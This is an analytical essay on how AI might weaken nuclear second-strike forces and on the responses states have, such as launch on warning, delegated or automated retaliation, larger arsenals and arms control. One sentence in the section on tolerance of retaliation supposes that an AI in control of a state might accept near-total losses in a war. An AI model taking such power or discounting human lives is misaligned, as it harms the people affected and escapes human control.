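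Glaser and Fetter mainly object that pursuing the option makes war more likely. If the chance of a war that would kill 100 million Americans were 1 percent per decade, the expected toll would be 1 million deaths per decade. Weapons that halved the war's toll but doubled its likelihood would leave expected deaths unchanged, and if they tripled its likelihood, expected deaths would rise to 1.5 million. Nobody can measure the effect on either the toll or the likelihood of war well enough to determine whether the weapons would save lives on average.

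The two sides also disagree about whether the United States could limit the damage at all. Glaser and Fetter cite a RAND estimate that 15 Chinese warheads would have survived an American attack on an alerted force in 2003, and 41 to 72 in 2017. They expected China to have about 100 mobile intercontinental missiles by 2030, and it already has about 130 launchers for them. Green and Long object that Glaser and Fetter consider China's countermeasures but not how the United States could respond to them. In a long conventional war, launcher crews would have to refuel, rest and communicate for weeks, so an attacker might find launchers that had been safe on the first day.

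### Whether AI could make leaders confident

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Lalwani imagined someone telling the president that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with 100 percent certainty. She doubted that a president would believe it, let alone attack because of it. That level of certainty would require ruling out the possibility that any disguise had fooled the system. Winter-Levy pointed out that the president would be firing hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons based on that belief. Nobody can rehearse the whole attack against the real target, just as hackers cannot fully test a cyber weapon on a rival's command network.

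The system could still build up a record, for instance by locating conventionally armed mobile missiles in a conventional war, where strikes would show whether it was right. But an attacker would need an extraordinarily long record to rely on it for a disarming strike. If the system had been right 500 times out of 500, its true error rate could still be as high as 0.6 percent, by the usual statistical standard. At that rate, the chance of being right about all of China's 130 or so intercontinental launchers would be only 46 percent. After 3,000 correct answers in a row, the same calculation gives 88 percent. Both figures assume that the nuclear launchers are no better hidden than the conventional ones, which is unlikely.

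Statisticians can estimate how many launchers a search has missed. Suppose two independent sensor networks watch the same country. One finds 120 launchers, the other finds 115, and 106 appear on both lists. The estimated total is 120 × 115 / 106, or about 130. Together the networks have found 129, so about one is probably missing. This would be a check on a machine's count, and AI could run it continuously across dozens of sources. It fails when the same trick defeats both networks. If ten more launchers sit in a tunnel that neither network can see into, the estimate stays at about 130.

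Better simulation would help in a similar way. A superhuman planner could simulate an attack millions of times, varying the weather, equipment failures and the rival's reactions, and find mistakes that human staff would miss. But Winter-Levy observed that a simulation is only as good as the attacker's knowledge of the target, and running it more often does not add to that knowledge. Only better intelligence can add to it, and AI might supply some by reading intercepted messages or stolen files.

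A president might also trust the system more than the evidence justified. If it had outperformed every human adviser for years, few officials would be able to find a flaw in its reasoning, and some would not want to be the one who delayed a decision. Leaders also do not always wait for good odds, as Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor showed. A president who expected an imminent attack might accept a 90 percent chance of success that they would have rejected a month earlier.

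### Tolerance of retaliation

AI might also make leaders less afraid of retaliation. Some writers on AI argue that a state with an automated economy would depend less on its population and could restore destroyed AI systems from copies stored elsewhere. An AI in control of a state might accept losing nearly everything if what survived could rebuild and had no rival. A human ruler who no longer needed workers or soldiers might care less about losing cities.

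In Tan's formula, this would lower *D*. If *D* fell from 1,000 to 100, the gain needed at a 90 percent chance of success would fall from 122 to 22. Raising the chance of success to 99 percent instead would have almost the same effect. A ruler who cared little about civilian deaths could therefore find a fairly unreliable strike attractive.

But copies of software are useless without machines to run them. Data centres, power stations and chip factories are large, fixed and easy to find, and a rival with 50 surviving warheads could aim at them instead of at cities. Glaser and Fetter warn that damage estimates are too low if they leave out energy, communications and ports, and an automated economy would rely on these even more heavily. Dispersing and burying the industry would reduce the danger but would be expensive and take years.

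Rulers indifferent to their people usually still value their own lives, their power and the organizations that keep them in office. The United States planned on this basis in 1980 by giving more weight to Soviet leaders and command posts as targets. Callous talk is a poor guide to behaviour. In 1957 Mao Zedong told a meeting of communist leaders in Moscow that if half of humanity died in a nuclear war, the other half would remain. China then built a small arsenal and promised never to use it first. But it had no means of disarming either superpower, so its restraint is weak evidence of what such a ruler would do with a capable first-strike force.

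Greater tolerance of damage would probably affect crises before it led anyone to order a disarming strike. If the stake were worth 20 to both sides, a leader who would lose 100 in a nuclear war could accept about a 20 percent risk of one, while a rival who would lose 1,000 should accept only about 2 percent. The more tolerant leader could win concessions by letting a confrontation become more dangerous than the rival could bear. If both leaders misjudged the other's limit, they could end up in a war that neither had planned.

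## Launching early, delegating or automating retaliation

An attacker would want to be nearly certain of success, so a threatened state can protect itself by making success doubtful. Building submarines or tunnels takes years, but a government can change its launch procedures much sooner. It can plan to fire its missiles before incoming warheads land, let officers fire if the leaders are dead, or leave part of the decision to a machine. Each of these changes makes retaliation after a real attack more likely, but also increases the risk that someone will start a nuclear war by mistake.

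### The minutes available for launch on warning

Launch on warning can deter even if it is unreliable. Suppose China had 100 loaded silos and an American strike would destroy 97 percent of the missiles still inside them. If China always waited for the strike to land, about three missiles would survive. If it had a 50 percent chance of firing in time, the attacker would face an even chance of retaliation with all 100. The United States has exploited this kind of doubt. In 1981 President Reagan signed a directive, quoted by Pimpale, that said the United States must leave Soviet planners with "strong uncertainty" about its response.

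The time left to decide is the missile's flight time minus the time needed for warning and launch. The table assumes four minutes for the alert to reach a command centre and another five to send the order and launch. The last two flight times are Pimpale's estimates for missiles fired on a low, flat path from a submarine near the coast.

| Incoming missile | Flight time | Time left to decide |
|---|---|---|
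| From another continent | 30 minutes | 21 minutes |
| From a submarine 4,000 km away | 14 minutes | 5 minutes |
| From a submarine near the coast, at a target 3,000 km away | 10 minutes | 1 minute |
| From a submarine near the coast, at a coastal target | Under 5 minutes | None |

Only the first case leaves the 15 minutes that Pimpale thinks leaders need. Even then, they would have only about 10 minutes to decide if they waited for a ground radar to confirm a satellite's report. A ground radar cannot detect warheads until they rise above the horizon, and the first American warning radars gave only about 15 minutes' notice. Other weapons could shorten the warning further. Cruise missiles fly too low for distant radars to detect, and Pimpale says no current satellite can pick up their heat. A weapon already in orbit could arrive with almost no warning.

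An attacker would still have to bring enough submarines close to shore without alarming its rival. Pimpale describes a 2006 article in which Lieber and Press calculated that a strike on Russia would take 2,890 warheads. They proposed keeping some American submarines at sea past their return dates while their replacements left on schedule, so that Russia would notice only a few late returns.

### American, Russian and Chinese practice

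The United States can launch on warning but has said it does not rely on doing so. In 1960 a White House planning board recommended waiting until a bomb had exploded, because missiles cannot be recalled. The 1981 directive kept that policy for missiles but required the Air Force to be ready to launch bombers, which can turn back. In 1997 a White House official said the policy was to confirm explosions before retaliating. Pimpale thinks this is probably still the policy. The United States can wait because its submarines would survive even if an attack destroyed every silo.

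Russia depends more on its silos and has more reason to launch quickly. Its 2020 policy allowed nuclear use on reliable information that ballistic missiles were heading for Russia. A 2024 revision extended this to mass launches of aircraft, cruise missiles and drones that cross the border. Pimpale reports that Russia's radars now cover every direction, but only six of ten planned warning satellites are in orbit. Outsiders don't know whether Russian leaders would order the early launch that the written policy permits.

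China has changed the most. *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* (Korda, 2026) sets out the Pentagon's latest evidence that China is pursuing what it calls an early warning counterstrike. Chinese satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes, and large radars can probably confirm the detection. In December 2024 Chinese forces fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training centre, which is the skill that launch on warning requires. *Launch on warning* (Gorgoń, 2026) argues that these sensors and the chain of command are better evidence of the change in Chinese doctrine than the growing number of warheads.

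Other evidence suggests that most of China's force could not yet launch on warning. A missile needs its warhead in place to do so, and Kristensen and Korda think nearly all Chinese warheads are still in storage. Korda's team has also been unable to confirm from satellite images that more than 100 of the new silos hold missiles, though the Pentagon may have secret sources. The Pentagon says corruption left some silos with lids that malfunctioned, and a ten-minute delay in opening a lid would be too long for launch on warning. China is probably still building the capability and practising with part of its force.

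Fear of AI may be one reason for China to continue. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles*, reports on a *New York Times* review of more than 100 Chinese studies, in which military researchers worried that American AI could help locate and strike China's missiles. This fear can't have been the original reason, because China was already building the silo fields in 2021, before today's AI models existed. Launch on warning is formally compatible with China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first, but a launch on a false warning would break that promise.

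### False alarms

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched several missiles. The system had registered sunlight reflected off clouds as the flame of rocket engines. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, suspected a fault because the attack seemed too small and the ground radars showed nothing. According to War on the Rocks, he reported a malfunction. Nobody knows what Soviet leaders would have done if he had reported an attack. The radars would still have shown nothing, but the leaders would have had only a few minutes to take that into account.

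The United States also had false alarms, including one caused by a training tape in 1979. In June 1980 a faulty computer chip made warning displays show a large Soviet attack, and bomber crews started their engines. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, later recalled being told by phone one night that hundreds of missiles were coming. He was a minute away from calling the president when he learned in a second call that it was a false alarm. Accounts differ on whether the tape or the chip caused the alarm he described.

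Convincing false alarms are more dangerous in a crisis because leaders have more reason to believe them. Suppose a warning system produces one such alarm every 20 years, and the chance of a real attack is 1 in 1,000 each year. About 98 percent of convincing alarms would then be false, and leaders would be right to wait. In a crisis, they might put the chance of an attack in the coming week at 10 percent. The chance of a false alarm that week would be only about 0.1 percent, so they should be 99 percent sure that an alarm was real. If they had misread their rival's intentions, they could reason correctly from their 10 percent estimate and still start a nuclear war over a false alarm.

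Shorter decision times make accidental war more likely. If a convincing false alarm occurs once every 20 years on average, and leaders would launch in 1 out of 100 such cases, the risk of accidental war over 50 years is about 2.5 percent. If haste raised the launch rate to 1 in 10, the risk would be about 22 percent.

### Authority given in advance

Rather than launch early, a state can make sure that someone will still be able to order retaliation after an attack. American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated authority to use nuclear weapons in various circumstances, as Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) note in *Out of the Loop*. With authority delegated, an attacker cannot prevent retaliation simply by killing the president.

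Delegation increases both the chance of retaliation and the chance of an unauthorized launch. Suppose an attack has an 80 percent chance of killing or cutting off any one commander, independently of the others. With one authorized commander, the chance that somebody can still give the order is 20 percent. With ten, it is 89 percent. But if each commander has a 0.1 percent chance per year of firing without good cause, ten commanders raise that risk to about 1 percent per year. Requiring two people to agree would reduce that risk but also make retaliation less certain.

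Britain uses letters to delegate decisions about nuclear retaliation. Each new prime minister writes identical instructions to the commanders of the four missile submarines, and the navy locks a copy in a safe on each boat. A commander may open it only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the British government. When a prime minister leaves office, the navy destroys the letters unopened. Former officials have described the likely choices as retaliating, holding back, leaving the decision to the commander, or putting the submarine under an ally's command. No letter has become public. According to a well-known story, commanders check whether BBC Radio 4 is on the air as one test of whether Britain still exists, but the government has never confirmed this.

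The letters work because a British submarine crew can fire without a code from London, so the system relies heavily on the crew's judgment. The main danger is that the crew wrongly believes the government is gone, which a rival could bring about by silencing every British transmitter, even by hacking. But a hidden submarine can wait for days and look for other evidence, which the crew of a threatened silo cannot. That makes the letters much safer than launch on warning, as long as the submarine stays hidden.

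### What is known about Perimeter

Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, describe the Soviet Union's Perimeter, also called Dead Hand, as a fundamentally defensive system. Once switched on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected them and had lost contact with the leadership, it transferred launch authority to officers in a protected bunker. If the officers decided to retaliate, rockets would fly over the country and radio the launch order to the surviving missiles.

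Former Soviet officers have confirmed this outline, and in 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said that Perimeter existed and was on duty. The better evidence indicates that it could not fire without a human decision, although popular accounts often say it could. Pimpale cites an interview with Danilevich, a retired Soviet general, who said that planners briefly considered full automation but thought the risk of accidental war too great. Outsiders don't know how the present version works, whether it is normally switched on, or whether it contains any AI.

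Moscow kept Perimeter secret, so its main purpose could not have been to frighten the Americans. Valery Yarynich, an officer who worked on it, said it was meant partly to reassure Soviet leaders. If they knew that retaliation would follow even if they were killed, they could wait when a doubtful warning came in. On that view, Perimeter reduced the pressure to launch on warning, but only if the leaders trusted it. There is no record of a leader deciding to wait because of it.

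### Experiments on automated threats

A leader could also use automation to make a threat more believable. Carrying out a nuclear threat against a state that can retaliate would be suicidal, so the other side may not believe the threat. A computer programmed to launch would do so regardless of the consequences. Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz tested this idea on British citizens and members of Parliament in *Delegating Destruction* (2026).

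Participants read a scenario in which Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and President Putin threatened to fire at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, people kept control of the launch, while in the other, Russian AI would fire automatically when warning systems detected NATO's attack. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed the order. Participants then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO attacked, and said whether they would support attacking anyway.

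| Sample | Belief that Russia would carry out the threat | Support for defying it | Belief in an accidental launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 citizens, September 2023 | 12 points higher with automation | Lower: 20 percent strongly opposed defying the threat, against 11 percent without automation | 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 citizens, February 2024 | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
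| 117 members of Parliament, October 2024 | No significant difference, about 39 percent in both versions | 9 points lower | No significant difference |

The second survey used milder wording and dropped a sentence saying that a computer would make the final decision. The members of Parliament also received the milder wording, and each read both versions.

Automation had some effect in every sample, but the effects are hard to reconcile. The politicians became less willing to defy the threat without becoming more convinced that Russia would carry it out. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimates, or thought an unprecedented machine would give them a better excuse for backing down. A difference of nine points in a sample of 117 is about ten people. Participants also knew that the system was switched on, whereas a real government would have to wonder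 whether Putin was bluffing.

The experiments concern a threat made to protect a conquest. Threats to retaliate for a nuclear attack are different because most people already believe that a country would carry them out if it could. Automating retaliation would add little to that belief and would mainly help get the order through after the leaders were dead. But the results suggest that a state might build such a system for defence and then find it useful for blackmail.

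### AI in launch decisions

The case for automation is that humans can hardly make the decision if missile flight times leave them only one minute. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in 2019 that the United States might therefore need an automated response system based on AI. Few other specialists agree, but support is much wider for using AI to help people interpret warnings. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, writes that AI could improve how the American system processes, checks and presents data. If AI could rule out a false alarm in seconds, leaders would have more time for the real decision.

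The strongest objection is that nobody can test a launch system on real nuclear attacks, because there have been almost none to learn from. Even if a system ran for twenty years without a false launch signal, the true rate could still be as high as one every seven years or so, at the usual 95% confidence level. Simulated alarms would not solve this, since few engineers would have thought to include the sunlight reflected off clouds that caused the Soviet false alarm of 1983. A rival with better AI might also search for inputs that fool the system into launching or into missing a real attack.

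Keeping a person in charge of the final step does not remove these problems. Automation bias, the habit of trusting a computer that has usually been right, might stop an officer in Petrov's position from overruling it. A model's output can also reflect its makers' fears. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union used a computer program, VRYAN, to estimate the risk of an American first strike. Its operators fed it selected data that tended to confirm their suspicions, and Schwartz and Horowitz say this contributed to the war scare of 1983.

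Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, sees benefits in using AI for planning and for predicting when equipment will need repair, but wants people to make the critical decisions. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, say the Pentagon currently gives AI for nuclear operations lower priority than AI for intelligence analysis, planning and office work, although the military is using it to help protect command networks from hackers.

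### Commitments to human control

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have now endorsed human control in some form. The table draws on the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. Israel and North Korea are not on its list.

| State | Statement | What people will control |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Report to a treaty conference, May 2026 | Informing and carrying out the president's decisions |
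| Britain and France | Joint paper with the United States, August 2022 | All actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use |
| Russia | Report to the same 2026 conference | Human judgment plays a "decisive role" in the nuclear field |
| China | Joint statement with the United States, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| India | Speech in Geneva, February 2026 | Decisions about nuclear weapons |
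| Pakistan | Submission to the United Nations | Supports human control and urges all nuclear states to endorse it |

The Western statements cover both the information that reaches a leader and the launch order, while the joint statement with China covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. They rule out a fully automatic launch, which hardly any government appears to want, but none of them would forbid launch on warning, letters of instruction in a submarine's safe, or a system like Perimeter that leaves the last step to an officer.

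Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) observes that governments have found it easy to disavow machine launch decisions but have not formally committed to renouncing them. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) adds that states have not agreed on what "human control" means. The Arms Control Association found no active talks among the major nuclear powers on how to put human control into practice. Verification would also be difficult, because an inspector could not easily tell whether there is a switch that hands control to software.

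Daryl Kimball, the association's director, calls the principle necessary but insufficient in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026). He wants a binding agreement, automated "firebreaks" that would stop AI from taking steps towards nuclear use, and an end to plans for prompt retaliation. The last proposal would do the most to prevent accidents, but it would be the hardest to accept for states whose missiles might be destroyed if they waited to launch.

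### Assured retaliation and accidental war

Two careful governments can disagree about whether a change in launch procedure reduces the risk of war. Suppose a state puts the risk of a disarming strike at 0.5 percent a year. It thinks launch on warning would cut this to 0.1 percent but add a 0.2 percent risk of war by mistake, so it sees the total risk fall from 0.5 to 0.3 percent. A rival that never meant to attack sees the risk rise from zero to 0.2 percent, and may respond by putting its own missiles on alert.

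Mutual assured destruction could therefore survive advances in AI in the narrow sense that retaliation remained likely, even as nuclear war became more likely. How much more likely depends on which forces stay hidden. A state with a hidden submarine can ignore a doubtful alarm and retaliate a week later if the attack turns out to be real. If AI exposed its submarines and mobile launchers, the state would have to rely on silos and quick decisions. Faster weapons and hacking could then leave too little time for even quick decisions, and the state would have to choose between delegating launch authority more widely and automating launch.

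## Larger arsenals, new delivery routes and agreed limits

A state that doubts its second-strike force can build more weapons, find delivery routes that missile defences don't cover, or negotiate limits on the systems that threaten it. These remedies take longer than changing launch procedures, but most are less likely to start a war by mistake.

### China's new silos and warheads

China had about 290 warheads in 2019 and has about 620 today, according to *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026). In March 2020 it began building 320 silos for solid-fuelled missiles, with 120 near Yumen, 110 near Hami and 90 near Ordos. Kristensen and colleagues count another 30 new silos for older liquid-fuelled missiles. The silos in the three fields are about three kilometres apart, too far for one warhead to destroy two of them.

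The American Physical Society estimates that each missile would cost $20 million, so filling the 320 silos would cost about $6.4 billion, not counting the silos and warheads. Aiming two warheads at each silo would take 640 American warheads, more than a third of those deployed. But silos take years to build, and satellite images still showed construction at all three fields six years after it began. Pimpale adds that a rival with much better AI might destroy each new silo for less than it cost to build.

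The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. It no longer repeats its earlier projection of 1,500 by 2035, and it reported that production slowed in 2024. Plutonium may also limit growth. In 2023 China had about 2.9 tonnes for weapons, enough for roughly 1,000 warheads at about 3 kilograms each. By one estimate, two new reactors could make 330 kilograms a year, enough for about 110 warheads, but China says the reactors are for civilian use.

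Some American forecasts go much higher. NIPP (2026), an American defence research institute, cites President Trump's statement in October 2025 that China would equal the United States within five years. China would have to add about 230 warheads a year to match the number the United States has deployed in that time, or more than 600 a year to match the whole American stockpile. It has added about 47 a year since 2019. Past forecasts also give reason for caution. In 1984 American military intelligence projected that China could have more than 800 warheads by 1994, but in 2020 the Pentagon put the total in the low 200s.

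### Fear of a first strike and other motives

Chinese officials say they keep their forces at the minimum national security requires and deny taking part in any arms race. Zhang, who draws on Chinese-language sources, thinks China's arsenal is growing mainly because of concern about American counterforce weapons and missile defences. In this account, China built its force of the 1980s against the Soviet Union and stopped once it could hit Soviet cities. After 2011 Beijing came to see the United States as its main adversary, and it set the scale of the new force during military reforms in 2015 and 2016.

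Zhao (2024), in *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy*, argues that political motives mattered more. American forces improved gradually, and China did not respond with a surge when the United States launched its missile defence programme in 1983 or abandoned the treaty limiting such defences in 2002. Decoys or manoeuvring weapons would also counter interceptors better than silos. Many Chinese nuclear experts did not expect the expansion. When the silos were discovered, officials stayed silent and then denied their existence, although they could have blamed the United States. In 2016 President Xi called nuclear weapons a "strategic pillar" of China's "great power status".

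Zhao's first point is weaker if Zhang is right that Beijing did not regard the United States as its main adversary until after 2011. Zhao's second point is evidence against missile defence as the main cause, but not against fear of a disarming strike, because Zhao grants that hundreds of silos may help prevent one. The silos also lie beyond the reach of American conventional cruise missiles, which suggests that China feared such a strike. The experts' surprise is better evidence that Xi made a political decision, although a leader can want both security and status. Fear of a disarming strike probably explains the choice of silos better than it explains their number and the speed of construction. Golden Dome can't have prompted the build-up, because Trump ordered it almost five years after construction began.

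### Loading more American and Russian warheads

The United States can expand its deployed force faster than China because it already has the warheads. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) explain in *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* that most of the US stockpile is in storage for possible loading onto missiles and aircraft. The 400 Minuteman missiles carry one warhead each but could carry up to three, which would add 800 warheads. The navy deploys 220 Trident missiles, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Nuclear Modernization Programs*. Loading each with eight warheads instead of four or five would add nearly 800. Together these steps would almost double the deployed force.

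The Navy could also reopen the four launch tubes it sealed on each submarine to comply with New START, according to TWZ's *What the Sunset of Key U.S.-Russia Nuclear Deal Could Mean for America's Stockpile*. The Air Force says it is ready to load more warheads on its Minuteman missiles if ordered. But some missiles would need new equipment to release several warheads, and TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads* says it is unclear how much this would cost or how long it would take.

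Adding warheads to submarines helps retaliation, because each boat that survives can do more damage. Adding them to silo-based missiles helps much less and makes each silo a more tempting target. Balzer nevertheless thinks the Trump administration would be right to load more warheads (*A Note on Uploading Nuclear Warheads*, 2026).

American officials say they need a stronger force to deter two rivals at once. Admiral Charles Richard, then head of US Strategic Command, said in *Testimony before the Senate Armed Services Committee* (2022) that the country had never faced two such nuclear powers at the same time. Russia blames the United States for the end of New START. Its envoy in Geneva said Washington wanted to use its capacity to load more warheads, according to *New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear Capability* (2026), a report by the Russian state media outlet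 Sputnik.

Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American team that negotiated New START, warned the Senate in February that Russia may be able to load warheads faster than the United States (Arms Control Association, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). Fielding new American missiles will take longer than loading warheads onto existing ones. The first Sentinels, which will replace the Minutemen, should arrive in the early 2030s (Losey 2026, *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile*). The Air Force may buy land for 120 new Sentinel silos, but these may only replace old ones (Hadley 2026, *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos*). Michigan Public (2026) puts the cost of upgrading existing American weapons at about a trillion dollars over the next decade, which leaves less money for expansion.

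### Routes around missile defences

Interceptors designed to hit warheads coasting through space cannot stop a torpedo, a low-flying cruise missile or a weapon already inside the country. The table separates what governments have demonstrated from what they or others only claim.

| Weapon | Tested or deployed | Unproven |
|---|---|---|
| Burevestnik, a Russian nuclear-powered cruise missile | Russia reported a flight of 14,000 km in 15 hours in October 2025 | Nearly unlimited range and reliable service |
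| Poseidon, a Russian nuclear-powered torpedo | Russia reported a run under nuclear power the same month | Range, speed and the size of the warhead |
| Avangard, a Russian hypersonic glider | Flight-tested, and in service since 2019 | Ability to get past newer defences |
| Chinese orbital glider | Flew about 40,000 km in July 2021 and came close to its target | Whether China will deploy it |
| Nuclear device hidden in a rival's territory | No confirmed case | Whether any state has tried |

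Burevestnik's reported flight implies an average speed of 930 kilometres an hour, about that of an airliner. It could take a long route around radars, but a fighter could shoot it down once it was detected. Its reactor also endangers Russia. In 2019 an explosion that American officials linked to the missile killed at least five people in the country's north. At a hypothetical 100 kilometres an hour, Poseidon would take about three days to travel 7,000 kilometres. Weapons this slow are nearly useless for a disarming strike, so they threaten a rival's ability to retaliate less than fast ones do.

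Avangard rides a ballistic missile and then glides through the upper atmosphere, below the altitude at which midcourse interceptors work. It can turn, so its landing point is hard to predict. An orbital weapon can approach from an unexpected direction, such as over the South Pole when most radars face north. The Soviet Union deployed a simpler version from 1969 to 1983. China's test lasted more than 100 minutes, but a weapon already in orbit would give so little warning that a rival might fear for its leaders and rely more on launch on warning. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty bans placing nuclear weapons in orbit, but lawyers disagree about whether it covers a weapon that comes down before completing an orbit.

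A hidden device would need no missile or launch site, but its owner would have to smuggle it in, protect it and maintain it for years. Many warheads contain tritium, about a quarter of which decays in five years. A secret device also deters nobody, and announcing it would set off a search. If the rival found one, it might treat the discovery as an attack in progress.

These weapons lower the fraction of an arsenal that a defence intercepts, but not the fraction that a first strike destroys. Avangard missiles sit in silos whose positions the United States knows, and Poseidon needs a submarine to carry it. The weapons also take a long time to develop. President Putin presented several of them in 2018 as a response to the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty sixteen years earlier, and two were still being tested in 2025. Russia does not publish their costs.

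### The ABM Treaty of 1972

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty protected each side's ability to retaliate by limiting missile defences. It allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two sites each, with up to 100 interceptors per site, and in 1974 they agreed to reduce this to one site each. The treaty also banned such defences at sea, in the air, in space and on mobile launchers. These limits meant that neither side had to build more missiles just to overwhelm the other's growing defences.

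President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in December 2001, arguing that it prevented the United States from defending itself against terrorists and smaller hostile states. The withdrawal took effect in June 2002. The next day, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, which would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles.

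Both countries kept reducing their deployed warheads for years after the withdrawal, and today's 44 American interceptors are still fewer than the 100 the treaty allowed at one site. Over time, though, the withdrawal led Russia to spend heavily on weapons to evade future defences, and no treaty now prevents the United States from putting interceptors in orbit.

### New START's expiry and the Shenzhen summit

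New START limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to Breaking Defense (2026). Russia suspended its compliance in February 2023. According to FAS's *The Aftermath*, American officials later judged that Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit in 2024, but not by much. The limits therefore mostly held for a time without full verification.

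In September 2025 Putin offered to respect New START's main limits for one more year. Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but he let the treaty expire on 5 February 2026 and called for a new one. His administration wants China included, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026). Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, which would have run out in August. In late September a Kremlin spokesman said negotiations should have begun "yesterday", as DeCamp (2026) reports in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*.

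On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their declaration, published in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), contains no limits, and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that the leaders set no timetable. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) found one small sign of movement in Xi's omission of China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it joins arms control. Trump told Fox News that China had asked the United States to cut 2,000 weapons in return for China halting the growth of its own arsenal.

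In the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Daryl Kimball proposes that states freeze the size of their nuclear forces and pledge not to load more warheads. These limits would slow the race in numbers. But if interceptors and sensors kept improving, these limits would also prevent a state whose weapons were becoming easier to destroy from using the easiest remedy, which is to add more.

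### Limits on interceptors, satellites and submarine hunting

A cap on interceptors would address that problem directly. The table shows how many warheads would have to survive a first strike for an average of ten to arrive, assuming that each interceptor has a 55 percent chance of success, the defender spreads its shots evenly, and the missiles release no decoys.

| Interceptors allowed | Surviving warheads needed | Arsenal needed if a strike destroys 90 percent |
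|---|---|---|
| 44 | 30 | 300 |
| 100 | 50 | 500 |
| 300 | about 100 | about 1,000 |
| 1,000 | about 250 | about 2,500 |

On these assumptions, China's present stockpile would be enough against 100 interceptors but not 300. Good decoys would reduce the number of warheads needed. Other states could verify a cap on orbital interceptors fairly well by tracking satellites, although an owner might disguise some interceptors as communication satellites.

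Pimpale also suggests capping satellite constellations and the computing power states use for military AI research. Both caps would be harder to define. A radar satellite that tracks launchers can also map floods or check compliance with a treaty, and its value depends partly on software that inspectors cannot see from the ground. Limits on computing would require access to data centres, and a state could claim a military project was civilian.

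Since the Cold War, analysts have also proposed sea areas where neither side would hunt the other's missile submarines. Such zones could prevent accidental encounters in a conventional war, but a quiet enough attack submarine might break the rule undetected. The zones would suit Russia and China, which keep their missile submarines in bastions (defended waters near home), more than the United States, whose submarines patrol the open ocean.

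### Why a state ahead in AI might sign

Pimpale doubts that a state with a large AI lead would accept such limits, because only its rival would gain. He argues that earlier treaties worked when they placed similar burdens on both sides. The ABM Treaty gives this view some support. The United States signed it when the Soviet Union was a formidable rival with defences of its own to give up, and withdrew when Russia was much weaker.

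However, a rival's hair-trigger posture, such as launch on warning, also endangers the leader. Suppose it adds a 0.2 percent risk of accidental war each year, and such a war would do the leader 1,000 units of harm. Over 20 years the risk comes to about 3.9 percent, an expected loss of about 39 units. A leader that valued its ability to disarm the rival at less than 39 units would do better to give it up, if that persuaded the rival to abandon the posture.

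The calculation changes for a leading power that expects to be able to disarm its rival within three years. It would face only a 0.6 percent risk in the meantime, an expected loss of 6, and might hope to end the danger by forcing the rival to surrender its weapons. The reply is therefore strongest when the lead is small or uncertain. Pimpale puts the American lead over China at about seven months and says it could easily reverse. A government that might fall behind in a few years has reason to want limits that would then protect it too.

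A threatened state can also offer to store its warheads away from its missiles if the leader limits its interceptors. Inspectors could check compliance, as New START inspectors once counted the warheads on individual missiles. The threatened state would need to know that it could restore its forces before the leader could break the agreement and gain a decisive advantage. It would have years of warning of a large interceptor constellation, much longer than it would need to put stored warheads back on missiles. But a secret advance in tracking submarines might give no warning.

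## Whether an AI lead can outpace a rival's repairs

A state whose submarines or launchers become easier to find can usually fix the problem if it has enough time. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy said the outcome depends on how fast AI progress turns into a military advantage and how fast threatened states adapt. If the advantage comes first, an attacker might be able to disarm its rival until the repairs are done.

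Suppose an attacker needs *F* years to turn better AI into a working force, and the rival takes *N* years to notice and another *R* years to repair the weakness. The rival is then exposed for *N* + *R* − *F* years, or not at all if that number is negative. If the attacker needs four years and the rival takes one year to notice and two to make repairs, the rival is never exposed. If AI cuts the attacker's time to one and a half years, the rival is exposed for 18 months.

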